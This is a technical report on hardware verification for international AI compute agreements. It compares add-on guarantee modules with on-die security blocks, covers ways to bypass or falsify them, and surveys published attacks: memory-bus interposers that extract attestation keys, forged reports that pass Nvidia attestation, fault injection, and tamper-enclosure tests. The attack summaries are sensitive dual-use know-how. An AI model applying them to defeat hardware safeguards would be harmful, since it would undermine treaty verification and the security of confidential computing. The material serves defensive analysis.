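A state that helps design a module could hide a flaw in a part of the design that auditors can see. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator with published constants. Someone who chose the constants in a particular way could predict its output, and auditors couldn't tell from the constants whether anyone had done so. If a guarantee processor created its keys with such a generator, a state that knew how the constants were chosen could forge the processor's reports.

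Publishing the design doesn't solve this problem, because reviewers can read every line and still miss a flaw. Aarne and Petrie propose that the designers justify each choice in detail to all the participating states. States could then object to an unexplained constant even if nobody could show how to exploit it. They think such a review could make existing open designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra acceptable, but that very suspicious states might insist on a new joint design. Physical defenses would be harder to review than logic, because the science is less mature and mathematical proof is less useful.

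If several states design a module together, more states have a chance to plant a flaw, but each also has a reason to look for flaws planted by the others. Fewer parties could sabotage a vendor's on-die block, but a distrustful verifier may already see one of them, the vendor's own government, as its main adversary. The vendor also has no obligation to explain its design choices.

### Why no single check is enough

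*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys threats and countermeasures from chip design through manufacturing, and concludes from them that no single technique is enough. Cankaya and colleagues list three attacks covered by the survey that a highly capable adversary could use: malicious blocks from outside suppliers, dopant-level Trojans, and the substitution of one die for another in a package. An update can't repair any of these once the chip is in use.

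A dopant-level Trojan changes the chemical treatment of some transistors but leaves the wiring as designed, so ordinary pictures of the chip's layers look correct. Other methods may still detect it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites a 2013 paper on stealthy Trojans of this kind, a 2014 paper on reverse-engineering dopant-level circuits, and a demonstration, in real silicon, of inserting a Trojan into a finished layout. Someone at the factory could therefore add a Trojan to a design that was clean when the auditors approved it.

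Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest assurance for the most critical chips. They also suggest neutral verification bodies and ways to share manufacturing data without revealing secrets.

That conclusion counts against both placements, but more against the on-die block. A module can combine an open design, destructive sampling, infrared inspection, FPGAs and processors from several manufacturers. An on-die block comes from the same factory as the rest of the accelerator, so voting can't check one manufacturer's work against another's, and destructive sampling exposes the vendor's secrets. The strictest assurance would also have to cover the circuits around the block, because a Trojan in the clock or debug circuits could defeat an uncompromised block. For a module, it would mainly have to cover the guarantee processor and its ports.

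Die substitution is an exception, because it threatens modules and chiplets more than on-die logic. Someone can swap a separate part after the auditors have approved it, while swapping on-die logic requires replacing the accelerator die. Because modules are separate, the parties could also replace them and keep the accelerators if auditors later found a Trojan, provided that the enclosure's design allowed authorized technicians to open it.

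## Threat analysis: running an accelerator without its module or around it

A prover doesn't need to find a flaw in a guarantee processor if the accelerator works just as well without it. The table lists four ways this could happen.

| Case | What a separate module relies on | What an on-die block gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever fitted the module | A complete count of accelerators, starting at the factory | There is no later fitting step to skip |
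| Someone removed the module | A sealed enclosure, and a way to make the accelerator useless outside it | An attacker has to alter the chip itself |
| Data travels by a second path | Control of every route in and out | Designers can put checks on internal paths |
| The module receives false readings | Signals that pass through other components | The signals stay inside the chip |

Putting a security block on the accelerator's die does not prevent bypass unless the computing circuits depend on that block. Nvidia's accelerators already have an on-die security block, but their owners can switch confidential mode off and keep computing.

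### Accelerators that never had a module

A state could keep accelerators that it bought before the treaty, divert new ones before anyone fits the modules, or secretly make accelerators without them. None of this leaves a broken seal for an inspector to find, so the defense is to keep an inventory of the hardware. Aarne and Petrie propose registering guarantee devices, other AI-relevant chips, data centers, chip factories and chipmaking equipment, with random on-site inspections of each. Inspectors would confirm that registered owners still have their devices, that chips without modules have not been combined into a powerful cluster, and that factories make only registered chips.

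The count would begin with a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. Aarne and Petrie expect high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of these chips, in a limited number of large data centers. They concede that a government could make companies falsify their records, and that proving no secret data center exists would be very hard. They think the unaccounted-for computing power could be reduced to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards. Their judgment is based on today's pattern of ownership, which a state preparing to cheat would try to change.

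Chips can also leave the register later. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could tamper with a few devices and report them lost. They propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Devices could log when they were on and off, and owners would have to explain any gaps.

An on-die block rules out diverting chips before a module is fitted, but a state with its own chip industry could still make chips without the block. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no device can stop a country from doing this, so separate modules and on-die blocks both need factory inspections.

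### Taking the accelerator out

Petrie and Aarne think attackers may find retrofitted parts easier to separate from an accelerator than integrated ones, and they would use a secure enclosure to compensate. If the treaty has to prevent later use, the enclosure's sensors must trigger a mechanism that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker reaches it. Charged capacitors could do this by sending a damaging voltage into the chip, and an outside manufacturer could add them without changing the accelerator die. Another option, available only to the vendor, is to spread antifuses throughout the die. These are tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage. With either method, a false alarm would destroy an expensive accelerator.

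A less violent method is to bind the accelerator to its enclosure with the key from a physically unclonable function. It could work as follows:

1. When technicians close the enclosure, the module derives the key from it.
2. The module uses this key to encrypt something the accelerator can't run without. This could be its firmware or its calibration data, the tuned settings it needs to work properly.
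3. At each start, the module derives the key again, decrypts the data and loads it into the accelerator.
4. If someone has damaged the enclosure, the key comes out wrong and the accelerator can't start.

Petrie and Aarne raise the main objection to this themselves. An attacker who obtains the firmware once can unlock every device, and one rogue vendor employee could leak it. Stronger enclosures wouldn't help, because the secret is the same in all of them. Owners of accelerators already in service might also have copies of the firmware from before it was encrypted.

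Calibration data would be a better secret if it differed from chip to chip, but anyone who obtained the vendor's tuning procedure could regenerate it. The vendor could also make each chip accept only firmware signed for its own serial number, so a copy from one device would not work in another. This would require changing how the chip boots, and it would not stop a vendor that was willing to sign new copies.

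Mutual authentication avoids the shared secret. The module sends the accelerator a random number and checks that the signature on the reply belongs to the right device. The accelerator tests the module in the same way and stops if the reply is wrong or missing. Nvidia's recent accelerators can already sign such replies, which would help a module detect that someone had replaced its accelerator with a decoy. For the accelerator to check the module, the vendor would need to supply new firmware, since commercial accelerators work without any module.

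An interlock is a weaker form of binding that prevents an accelerator without its module from joining an encrypted cluster. But a state that removed thousands of modules could still connect the accelerators to one another in the ordinary way.

An on-die block has no cable to unplug, so an attacker must edit microscopic circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes adding to that work by using many security blocks, each controlling a small but essential piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data. To use the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. The paper estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari thinks the allowance of 40,000 transistors per block is tight once designers add defenses against voltage glitches and power analysis. The blocks are also exposed across the chip's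 surface, with no single protective boundary around them.

### Licenses that expire

The same design uses expiring licenses, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location. The licenses work much like those in Petrie's firmware scheme, except that each block generates a random number and the licensing authority signs a license valid only for that number. An owner can't reuse an old license because the next random number will be different. The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that is unplugged to be moved loses its remaining allowance, which makes theft less useful.

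How well a separate module resists removal depends heavily on which component checks the license. If the module checks it and blocks the accelerator's data when the license expires, removing the module also removes the check. An accelerator that checks the license in its own circuits stops working when the license expires, wherever it is installed.

Shorter licenses limit what a state can do after it breaks with a treaty. In Shavit's example, 314 H100s take a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. At that rate, 100,000 H100s could still perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations with a week's allowance left, or just under 10²⁵ with a day's. However, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licenses that last long enough, perhaps days, for owners to restore a broken connection to the licensing authority. The random numbers also add up to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, which could worry the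 owner of a data center that is deliberately cut off from outside networks.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies forged licenses as a key risk. In the embedded design, the main version of the block stores only a public key, so taking the chip apart would not help anyone forge a license. The danger shifts to the licensing authority's private keys. A thief who stole them could unlock every chip, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. The paper suggests backing up the keys in several places, dividing control of them among several parties, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

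Other licensing schemes need a record of used licenses or remaining allowances that persists when the power is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that ordinary flash memory might be safe enough for this inside a secure enclosure with a filtered power supply. A separate module could include such memory without the vendor's help.

### Recognizing a chip by its physical traits

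A decoy could pass a signature check if an attacker had extracted the real accelerator's key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU by small manufacturing differences instead. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used such differences to tell apart otherwise indistinguishable devices through a web browser.

Tee and Happel's program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter over many rounds. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a number, called a seed, that determines the delays and the competing threads. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so an owner can't record one fingerprint and replay it for every check. The verifier would record the chip's fingerprints for many seeds before it is sold and later ask for one of them.

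They tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, using two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU. Eight runs from each set of ten went into the register, and the other two served as tests. A single test run identified the correct GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 percent.

A treaty might cover hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which would be much harder to tell apart than 24. The test always chose the closest match on the register, so it did not measure how reliably the method would reject an unregistered decoy. Tee and Happel say they still need to establish whether fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use. The method would also fail if an attacker could simulate the chip quickly enough to answer without it.

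Timing causes a further problem when the fingerprint is used to prove where a chip is. The verifier uses the delay in the reply to calculate the chip's maximum distance, but that delay includes the roughly 2.9 seconds the program takes to run. If an owner made the program run 1 percent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide a move of about 2,900 kilometers, assuming the signals travel over optical fiber.

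*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of memory. On an RTX 5090 under full load, the pattern barely changed in six hours, which is encouraging, but six hours is far shorter than a chip's working life. The paper's reported 100 percent accuracy is for distinguishing the RTX 5090 from a different product, the RTX PRO 6000. The method looks more useful for detecting the substitution of a cheaper model, since a V100, an H200 and a B200 each had a recognizably different memory layout.

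According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), hardware fingerprints resist cloning and relay attacks far better than software ones, but are less secure than a dedicated security component. For a guarantee module, they would work best as a second check alongside keys. The module could fingerprint its accelerator at unpredictable times and report if it had been swapped. The fingerprints would not show what the accelerator did between tests.

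### A second path for data

Even a module that stays in place is of little use if data can go around it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that malicious chips could exchange data without logging it, or a malicious CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant accelerator. Petrie and Aarne add that hidden bridge devices could join clusters the owner has declared separate.

An interlock on the only path would deal with all of these, but the verifier first has to establish that no other path exists. Inspectors can trace cables and seal unused connectors. An undocumented port or a connection hidden in the circuit board would be harder to find, though the vendor's design files would help a great deal.

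The data-center taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose depend on the same assumption. A permitted cable can also carry a hidden signal, for example in the polarization or phase of light in an optical fiber. A device that retransmits the data as a new signal removes the hidden one, but a device that only monitors the cable does not.

Ordinary training needs very fast links between accelerators, and these are hard to hide. A slow hidden link could still matter, because some newer training methods need much less communication. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on widely separated machines that synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

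With on-die security blocks, the equivalent of bypassing the module is running a workload only on circuits that have no checks. Auditors would therefore have to confirm from the chip's layout that several security blocks control every path for computing or moving data.

### False readings

A prover can also falsify what the module measures without tampering with the module or its cables. One remedy is to measure at a point the workload can't avoid, as Petrie's chiplet beneath the memory stacks would.

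On-die logic has its clearest advantage over a separate module here, but that advantage doesn't hold against the vendor. If the block depends on the vendor's firmware for its readings, the vendor could falsify them on every chip with one update.

Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping old usage logs and rechecking them whenever the software for recognizing forbidden work improves. Disguised work that goes undetected today might therefore be caught later.

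### Covert and overt violators

The prospect of later discovery deters only a covert adversary, who also has to limit how many people know. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. They think a state's covert operation could involve hundreds. A defense can succeed against a covert adversary without stopping a single accelerator if it creates a risk of exposure. Registers, cameras and fingerprints all do this, and so does a regular "all OK" message from each device, if inspectors investigate when the messages stop.

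Ansari argues that even a state with specialized laboratories could not economically edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. This argument is good for on-die logic but weaker for separate modules, because opening an enclosure may take far less skill than editing a chip, and one rack-sized enclosure could give an attacker 72 accelerators.

A state that openly defies verification can ignore alarms and refuse fingerprint tests. Encrypted firmware would delay it only until it obtained an unencrypted copy. The defenses that could still work are an enclosure that disables the accelerator before anyone can separate it from its module, and licenses that the accelerator's own circuits enforce. A logic flaw in either could be worse than a physical weakness, because the state could exploit it across its whole fleet.

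Petrie and Aarne ask only for enough security that cheating isn't worthwhile for most actors. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for making secret violations less worthwhile. That precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after joining.

### Which defenses need the vendor

| Defense | What outsiders could do alone | What would need the vendor |
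|---|---|---|
| Registers and inspections | Count and inspect the chips they can find | Provide production and sales records |
| Sole-path placement | Replace the network controller and seal visible ports | Disclose every port, and open proprietary links such as NVLink |
| Disabling the accelerator | Add capacitors inside the enclosure | Build antifuses into the die |
| Encrypted firmware or calibration data | Derive the key from the enclosure | Keep readable copies secret and make older versions unusable |
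| Expiring licenses | Enforce them while the module is in place | Make the accelerator enforce them by itself |
| Mutual authentication | Check the accelerator's existing key | Make the accelerator stop without its module |
| Fingerprinting | Record and test chips | Help show that nobody can simulate them |

With only limited help from the vendor, an outside group could therefore build a module that makes covert cheating risky. But to keep an accelerator from working after an overt adversary tears it out, the group would need either the vendor's cooperation or an enclosure that reliably destroys the chip first.

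The vendor's cooperation gives less protection when the accelerators are in its own country. The US government could order Nvidia to sign firmware that no longer checks for a module, and the Chinese government could order Huawei to do the same.

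## Attack experiments on chip-level security

A prover that gets no help from the vendor can still try to break the security hardware. Researchers have done this to many commercial chips, and some of the attacks published since 2025 used less than $1,000 of equipment. Most of the targets were server CPUs, which Nvidia's confidential computing depends on.

### Tapping the memory bus

A server's CPU keeps most of its working data in memory modules that plug into sockets on the motherboard. Under confidential computing, the CPU encrypts this data on its way out, so a tap on the connection should reveal nothing useful. Researchers tap it with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. (The silicon interposer inside a chip package is a different thing.)

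In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) attacked Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs. SGX encrypted the data but not the memory addresses, so they could extract confidential data from a spell checker and a database by watching which addresses the CPU requested. A setup for such an attack reportedly cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on protected CPUs often argued that physical attacks required well-equipped laboratories.

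Three attacks disclosed in autumn 2025 made that argument hard to sustain. The cheapest, Battering RAM, uses a board that costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Intel and AMD had already released fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, but the board gets past startup checks because it behaves normally while the server starts. It can then redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025).

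In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University eavesdropped without altering anything. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, they obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes, and Intel's verification software accepted the reports they forged with it. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks that let anyone with an approved CPU join.

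Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, extended this attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built the interposer from secondhand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack works because server CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. An observer who works out what some of these values stand for can recognize them when they reappear. The team recovered an Intel-certified key from a single signing operation on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign reports for machines with no protection running.

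| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |
| Access | The motherboard, plus administrator privileges | The motherboard | The motherboard, plus control of the operating system |
| Equipment cost | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
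| Result | Reading and corruption of protected data | An attestation key, and forged reports | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| Vendors' reply | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model | Intel: outside the threat model | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |

### Why the vendors don't count these as failures

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and repeats that Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD took the same position on both attacks that affected it, and announced no plans for a fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to the Battering RAM team, or in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks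 on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

This exclusion is fairly reasonable for a cloud company's customers. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a follow-up that proposes having an organization vouch for particular machines, points out that an attacker has to install the interposer by hand, so guarded data centers resist these attacks better. In a treaty, however, the guards work for the prover. The blockchain networks were in a similar position, since they also relied on hardware held by people they had no reason to trust. *WireTap* advised them to stop admitting arbitrary participants. A treaty verifier can't follow that advice, because the distrusted owner is the party it has to check.

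A fix would also require new chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in its current CPUs. The older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write, but *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. Intel dropped that protection in the server version so that SGX could cover up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

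A guarantee processor needs far less than a terabyte of memory, so its designers could use the stronger kind of encryption or keep all its keys in on-chip memory, where there is no socket to tap. If they built it from an ordinary server CPU to save time, it would have the same weakness as that CPU.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong computer

TEE.fail also describes using forged CPU reports to get around Nvidia's attestation. A careful customer checks the evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's evidence with the key they had extracted, and presented a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications built on a software kit called dstack accepted the combination, so the workloads passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection.

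This attack worked because the two sets of evidence were not bound together, so nothing the applications checked showed that the GPU belonged to that computer. The GPU's root of trust was not broken, since its private key stayed on the die and its report was true of the GPU that signed it. The attack is a working example of the relay problem that Nertney and Gilson listed as unsolved.

Better binding would solve only part of this problem. If each GPU report included a fingerprint of the encryption key that the GPU shares with its virtual machine, a prover could no longer borrow a report from another computer. But a prover with a stolen CPU key could still run an ordinary program that posed as a confidential virtual machine, connect it to a real GPU in the same server, and obtain a correctly bound report, because the GPU cannot independently check whether the program is protected. In SecurityWeek,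 the TEE.fail team called confidential virtual machines the "trust anchor" for Nvidia's GPU confidential computing. Gu and colleagues likewise warn that compromising the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU.

Under a treaty, a prover could use this attack to declare a permitted job, produce false evidence that approved software was controlling a registered GPU, and train a forbidden model on that GPU. A register of GPU keys would not expose the lie, because the GPU responding would be the registered one. A usage total signed by the GPU itself, or a guarantee module that authenticates the accelerator directly, would make the evidence less dependent on the CPU, and the verifier would no longer rely on a key that someone can extract with a soldering iron and a few secondhand parts.

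### Little published work on Nvidia's root of trust

Very little research published in 2025 or 2026 attacks Nvidia's on-die root of trust itself. The most thorough study is by Gu and colleagues, who examined an H100 with the access of someone who controls the host computer. They needed no special equipment beyond the server. They mapped the chip's security processors and looked for leaks in the traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

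Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's system encrypts the contents of management commands but leaves much of the surrounding information readable, including the pointers that show which command to read or write next. A hostile host could use this information to follow the GPU's management activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing its memory was also unprotected. They reported the flaws to Nvidia's security team. They did not extract a device key or get the GPU to sign a false report.

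*GPUBreach*, from heise online, describes another attack, which flips bits in a GPU's memory by disturbing neighboring cells. The attackers could then read and write any of the GPU's memory, and they used flaws in Nvidia's drivers to take over the host as well. This is a serious threat to a cloud company that rents GPUs to strangers. A state that owns the server would gain less because it already controls the host, and the attack does not target the security processors or their keys.

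Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its threat model but promises protection against basic ones. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the system should withstand, for example, interposers on the PCIe connection and DDR memory. Nvidia encrypts the PCIe traffic so that repeated messages look different each time. For the server's main memory, it relies on protection from the CPU vendors, who exclude interposers from their threat models. TEE.fail exploited this difference between the policies by placing an interposer on the main memory.

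According to Gu and colleagues, data in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is not encrypted while the GPU works on it. The data is protected physically, because the memory has no socket and its connections run inside the package. They expect that opening a package to probe those connections would be difficult and would often destroy the chip, but they did not try it. If they are right, this supports putting checking logic inside the package or on the die.

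The scarcity of publicly known successful attacks on Nvidia's root of trust is only weak evidence of its strength. Nvidia's secrecy makes the chip hard to study, and few academic groups can afford to destroy data-center GPUs. A state that had broken the root of trust would probably keep the attack secret.

### How AMD's on-die security processor failed

AMD's server CPUs show more about how an on-die security block can fail, because researchers have been attacking them for longer. The AMD Security Processor is a small processor on the CPU die that protects the chip's attestation secrets, much as SEC2 does on an Nvidia GPU. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues took control of it by disturbing the chip's supply voltage. The attack worked even though the processor is on the die, because its power still came from outside.

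In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software-only attack on the same kind of processor in AMD's EPYC Milan CPUs. The researchers first ran their own code on the security processor, then exploited weak access control in the circuit that manages the chip's fuses. This let them extract the root seed, from which AMD's chips derive the keys that sign attestation reports. Each key depends on both the seed and the firmware version, so someone with the seed can produce a report that lists newer firmware than the chip is running.

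An update can block the researchers' attack, but it can't replace a secret already stored in the fuses. A verifier would have to stop accepting the affected chips or find other evidence for them.

AMD sometimes fixes problems that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a different attack, which requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on the security processor. AMD released the first fixes in November 2025, nine months before it made the problem public. AMD says it also issued an update after Google researchers found that malicious microcode could remove the protection from a confidential virtual machine. Unlike the flaws behind the memory-bus attacks, these were in code that AMD could change.

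A prover could repeat a software attack like the one on Milan across a data center without opening a server, so a sealed enclosure would not stop it. An open guarantee processor could also have such a flaw, but foreign experts could search its code for it first.

### Fault injection on small security chips

A guarantee processor built around something like OpenTitan would resemble a microcontroller more than a server CPU. Attackers usually target such chips with fault injection, a well-timed physical disturbance. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) lists lasers and electromagnetic pulses among the tools. It also describes invasive methods such as ion-beam milling, which use equipment that chipmakers bought to diagnose failed parts.

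Raspberry Pi, the British computer maker, ran an open test of chip-level security in 2024. It stored a secret in the one-time-programmable memory of its RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar, and offered a prize, eventually $20,000, to anyone who could extract it. The chip had secure boot and circuits to detect voltage glitches. In January 2025 Raspberry Pi announced four winners, all of whom needed physical access to the chip. Two used voltage glitches, one used a laser, and the security company IOActive read the memory cells with an ion beam. A separate team, working on commission, also got past the chip's defenses with electromagnetic pulses. Raspberry Pi published the attacks and later revised the silicon, but the revision did not help owners of the earlier version.

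The result is discouraging, even though the RP2350 is a cheap general-purpose part and a guarantee processor would have stronger countermeasures and an enclosure around it. In about five months, outsiders found several independent ways into a chip with deliberate defenses, for a prize far below what a state would spend. The contest also supports open testing before deployment, since the designers learned of the flaws in time to correct later chips. Under a treaty, a similar contest should take place before anyone seals 100,000 modules around accelerators.

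Another weak point is the separate flash chip in which many computers store a counter that can only go up. The counter lets the processor detect when someone has restored old data. *Hello Again* (2026) defeated this protection with a custom board placed between the flash chip and the mainboard of a Framework laptop. On Intel systems, the attack depended on Winbond flash chips, which leak the key that protects the counter, and a weakness in how Intel uses the chips made the counter easier to forge. On AMD systems, a flaw in how the computer uses the counter made the attack possible even with a sound flash chip. *Hello Again* used the attack to keep guessing a Windows PIN.

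The same attack could restore a license that an accelerator had already used up, or erase a record of when its protected mode was off. Petrie's firmware licensing scheme needs this sort of memory, and on the H100 some of it may be in a separate controller. Keeping the record on the same die as the logic that checks it would remove the exposed connection. A module could instead enclose both chips.

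No one seems to have published an attack on a guarantee chiplet, and there is no product to attack. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* warns that a central security chiplet can monitor neighboring chiplets only to a limited extent, so a malicious chiplet could bypass it, and that an untrusted manufacturer could compromise the security chiplet itself. According to the paper, physical attacks on chiplet-based AI systems are as realistic as those on ordinary chips.

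### From one machine to thousands

These experiments broke the security of individual machines, but none measured what it would cost to break thousands without being detected, which a covert violator would have to do to hide a large training run.

The number of machines the prover must attack depends partly on the verifier's records. After extracting a single key, the TEE.fail team could sign a report for any machine, because the verifying software accepted every key Intel had certified. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific CPUs known to be in secure places, and some blockchain services have begun to do this. A treaty verifier could also keep a list of approved CPUs, but it would have no assurance that they were in secure places. If the list tied each key to one machine, the prover would have to extract a key from every server it wanted to lie about.

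That might still be affordable. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, has 12,500 servers. If each server's key took 45 minutes to extract, as in WireTap, the work would take 9,375 hours, or about 117 eight-hour days for ten teams, and each team could reuse its equipment. This is only a rough figure because WireTap attacked an older generation of CPUs. It also leaves out the time needed for taking servers out of service and for failed attempts. Hiding months of this work from inspectors and staff could be harder than extracting the keys.

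Once the prover has a key, it can remove the interposer and forge reports until the key changes or the verifier revokes it. An inspector who opened the server a month later might find nothing unusual. A tamper-evident enclosure would help by showing that someone had been inside, even if it did nothing to strengthen the CPU.

Nobody has published a figure like WireTap's for accelerators, such as how long it takes to extract a key from an H100 by opening its package, or how many GPUs an attacker would ruin in the process. Ansari's argument that a state could not economically probe thousands of chips is plausible, but no experiment has tested it.

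## Tests of sealed enclosures and tamper evidence

Most of the memory-bus attacks on server CPUs began with someone opening the server and fitting a small board under a memory module. A secure enclosure should either leave evidence of that entry or erase the keys before the attacker reaches them. Companies have sold enclosures like this for decades, but these hold small cryptographic devices that give off little heat.

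### How an enclosure detects entry

The simplest enclosures have seals that an inspector checks for damage. Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear materials would be fairly simple to adapt. They concede that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators unnoticed. Data centers usually have cameras already, but these belong to the prover, so a treaty verifier would need its own.

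The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* recounts how electronic tamper sensing developed through a long contest with attackers. Early security modules lost power, and therefore their keys, when someone opened the lid. Attackers could drill through the lid instead, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors and later filled the case with epoxy resin. But someone with a few minutes alone with the module could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and attach a probe. IBM then wound fine wire around the electronics before adding the epoxy, so that cutting the wire erased the keys.

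IBM's 4758, a plug-in card for banks, replaced the wire with four overlapping zigzag conductors in a urethane sheet. The filling is chemically similar to the sheet, so trying to remove one is likely to damage the other. Memory chips can keep their contents for minutes without power if they are very cold, and X-rays can have a similar effect, so the 4758 also has temperature and radiation sensors that trigger erasure.

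A mesh like this needs power from the day it leaves the factory, but an enclosure that uses a physically unclonable function (PUF) does not. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes one type, in which electrodes in the wall form many small capacitances that differ slightly between enclosures. When the device starts, it measures these capacitances and uses them to compute a key that decrypts its other secrets.

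Drilling changes the capacitances, but so do heat, humidity and age, and the device needs an error-correcting code to recover the same key each time. Unfortunately, a code that corrects for a warm day may also correct for a small hole. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculated how much room this leaves. Let A be the original measurements, B the device's later ones, and E the ones an attacker can still recover after drilling. Roughly, each measured cell can contribute at most

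*I*(A;B) − *I*(A;E)

bits of secret key, where *I*(A;B) is the information that B provides about A. For 128-bit security, they found that a practical design needs at least 459 cells. They also showed that 1,400 cells are enough if the drill destroys 18 percent of them, or 36 percent if the attacker can read the raw analog values. One earlier implementation, they proved, must either leak information about its key or be insecure in some other way.

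The protection therefore depends on the drill destroying a substantial part of the wall. A finer tool destroys fewer cells, and the same hole destroys a smaller share of a larger wall. A rack-sized enclosure would probably need many separately monitored sections.

### Radio sensing in a working server

Meshes are difficult to extend to a whole server and can't be resealed once opened. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) tests radio waves instead. Antennas inside a metal case send and receive signals, and a monitor compares the reflections with an earlier recording. A foreign object changes the reflections and sets off an alarm.

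In tests of the system, a robot pushed metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system reliably detected needles only 0.1 millimeters thick once they were 16 millimeters deep. Detection was harder in a running Dell server because fans and temperature swings disturb the signal. The robot repeatedly inserted a 1-millimeter needle 40 millimeters deep into the server over ten days. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with cheap commercial radio chips.

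Staat and colleagues chose the alarm threshold for these counts so that no normal reading would cause a false alarm, which probably makes detection look better than it is. The robot used existing holes instead of drilling, and detection was weak close to the lid. A plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might also be harder to detect. The laboratory instrument took 250 milliseconds per reading and the cheap chips took 700, although nobody had tried to make them faster.

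In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) dispute the original team's assumption that attackers could not predict how their tampering would affect the signal. They argue that a determined attacker could copy or simulate the inside of the case. A state under a treaty would be well placed to do this because it would have thousands of nearly identical servers to practice on.

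Radio sensing makes repairs easier, since a technician can open the case, close it and record a new reference. But a prover who could do this alone could alter the hardware and register the altered version as normal, so the system would have to require the verifier's approval for each new reference.

### From erased keys to destroyed chips

The usual response to an alarm is to erase the keys. A guarantee processor without its key can't sign reports, which may be enough if the treaty only requires proof of past use. But the accelerator still works, so Petrie and colleagues include permanent disablement as an option. Besides capacitors and antifuses, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting nanothermite, which produces intense heat, on the surface of the chip.

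*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas conference, describes eight tests of a cruder method, using small explosives on Nvidia's P100, an older data-center GPU. Most of the tests used industrial detonators, which cost about $9 each. Four tests destroyed the chip and one knocked it loose. In the other three, the chip survived or the result was unclear.

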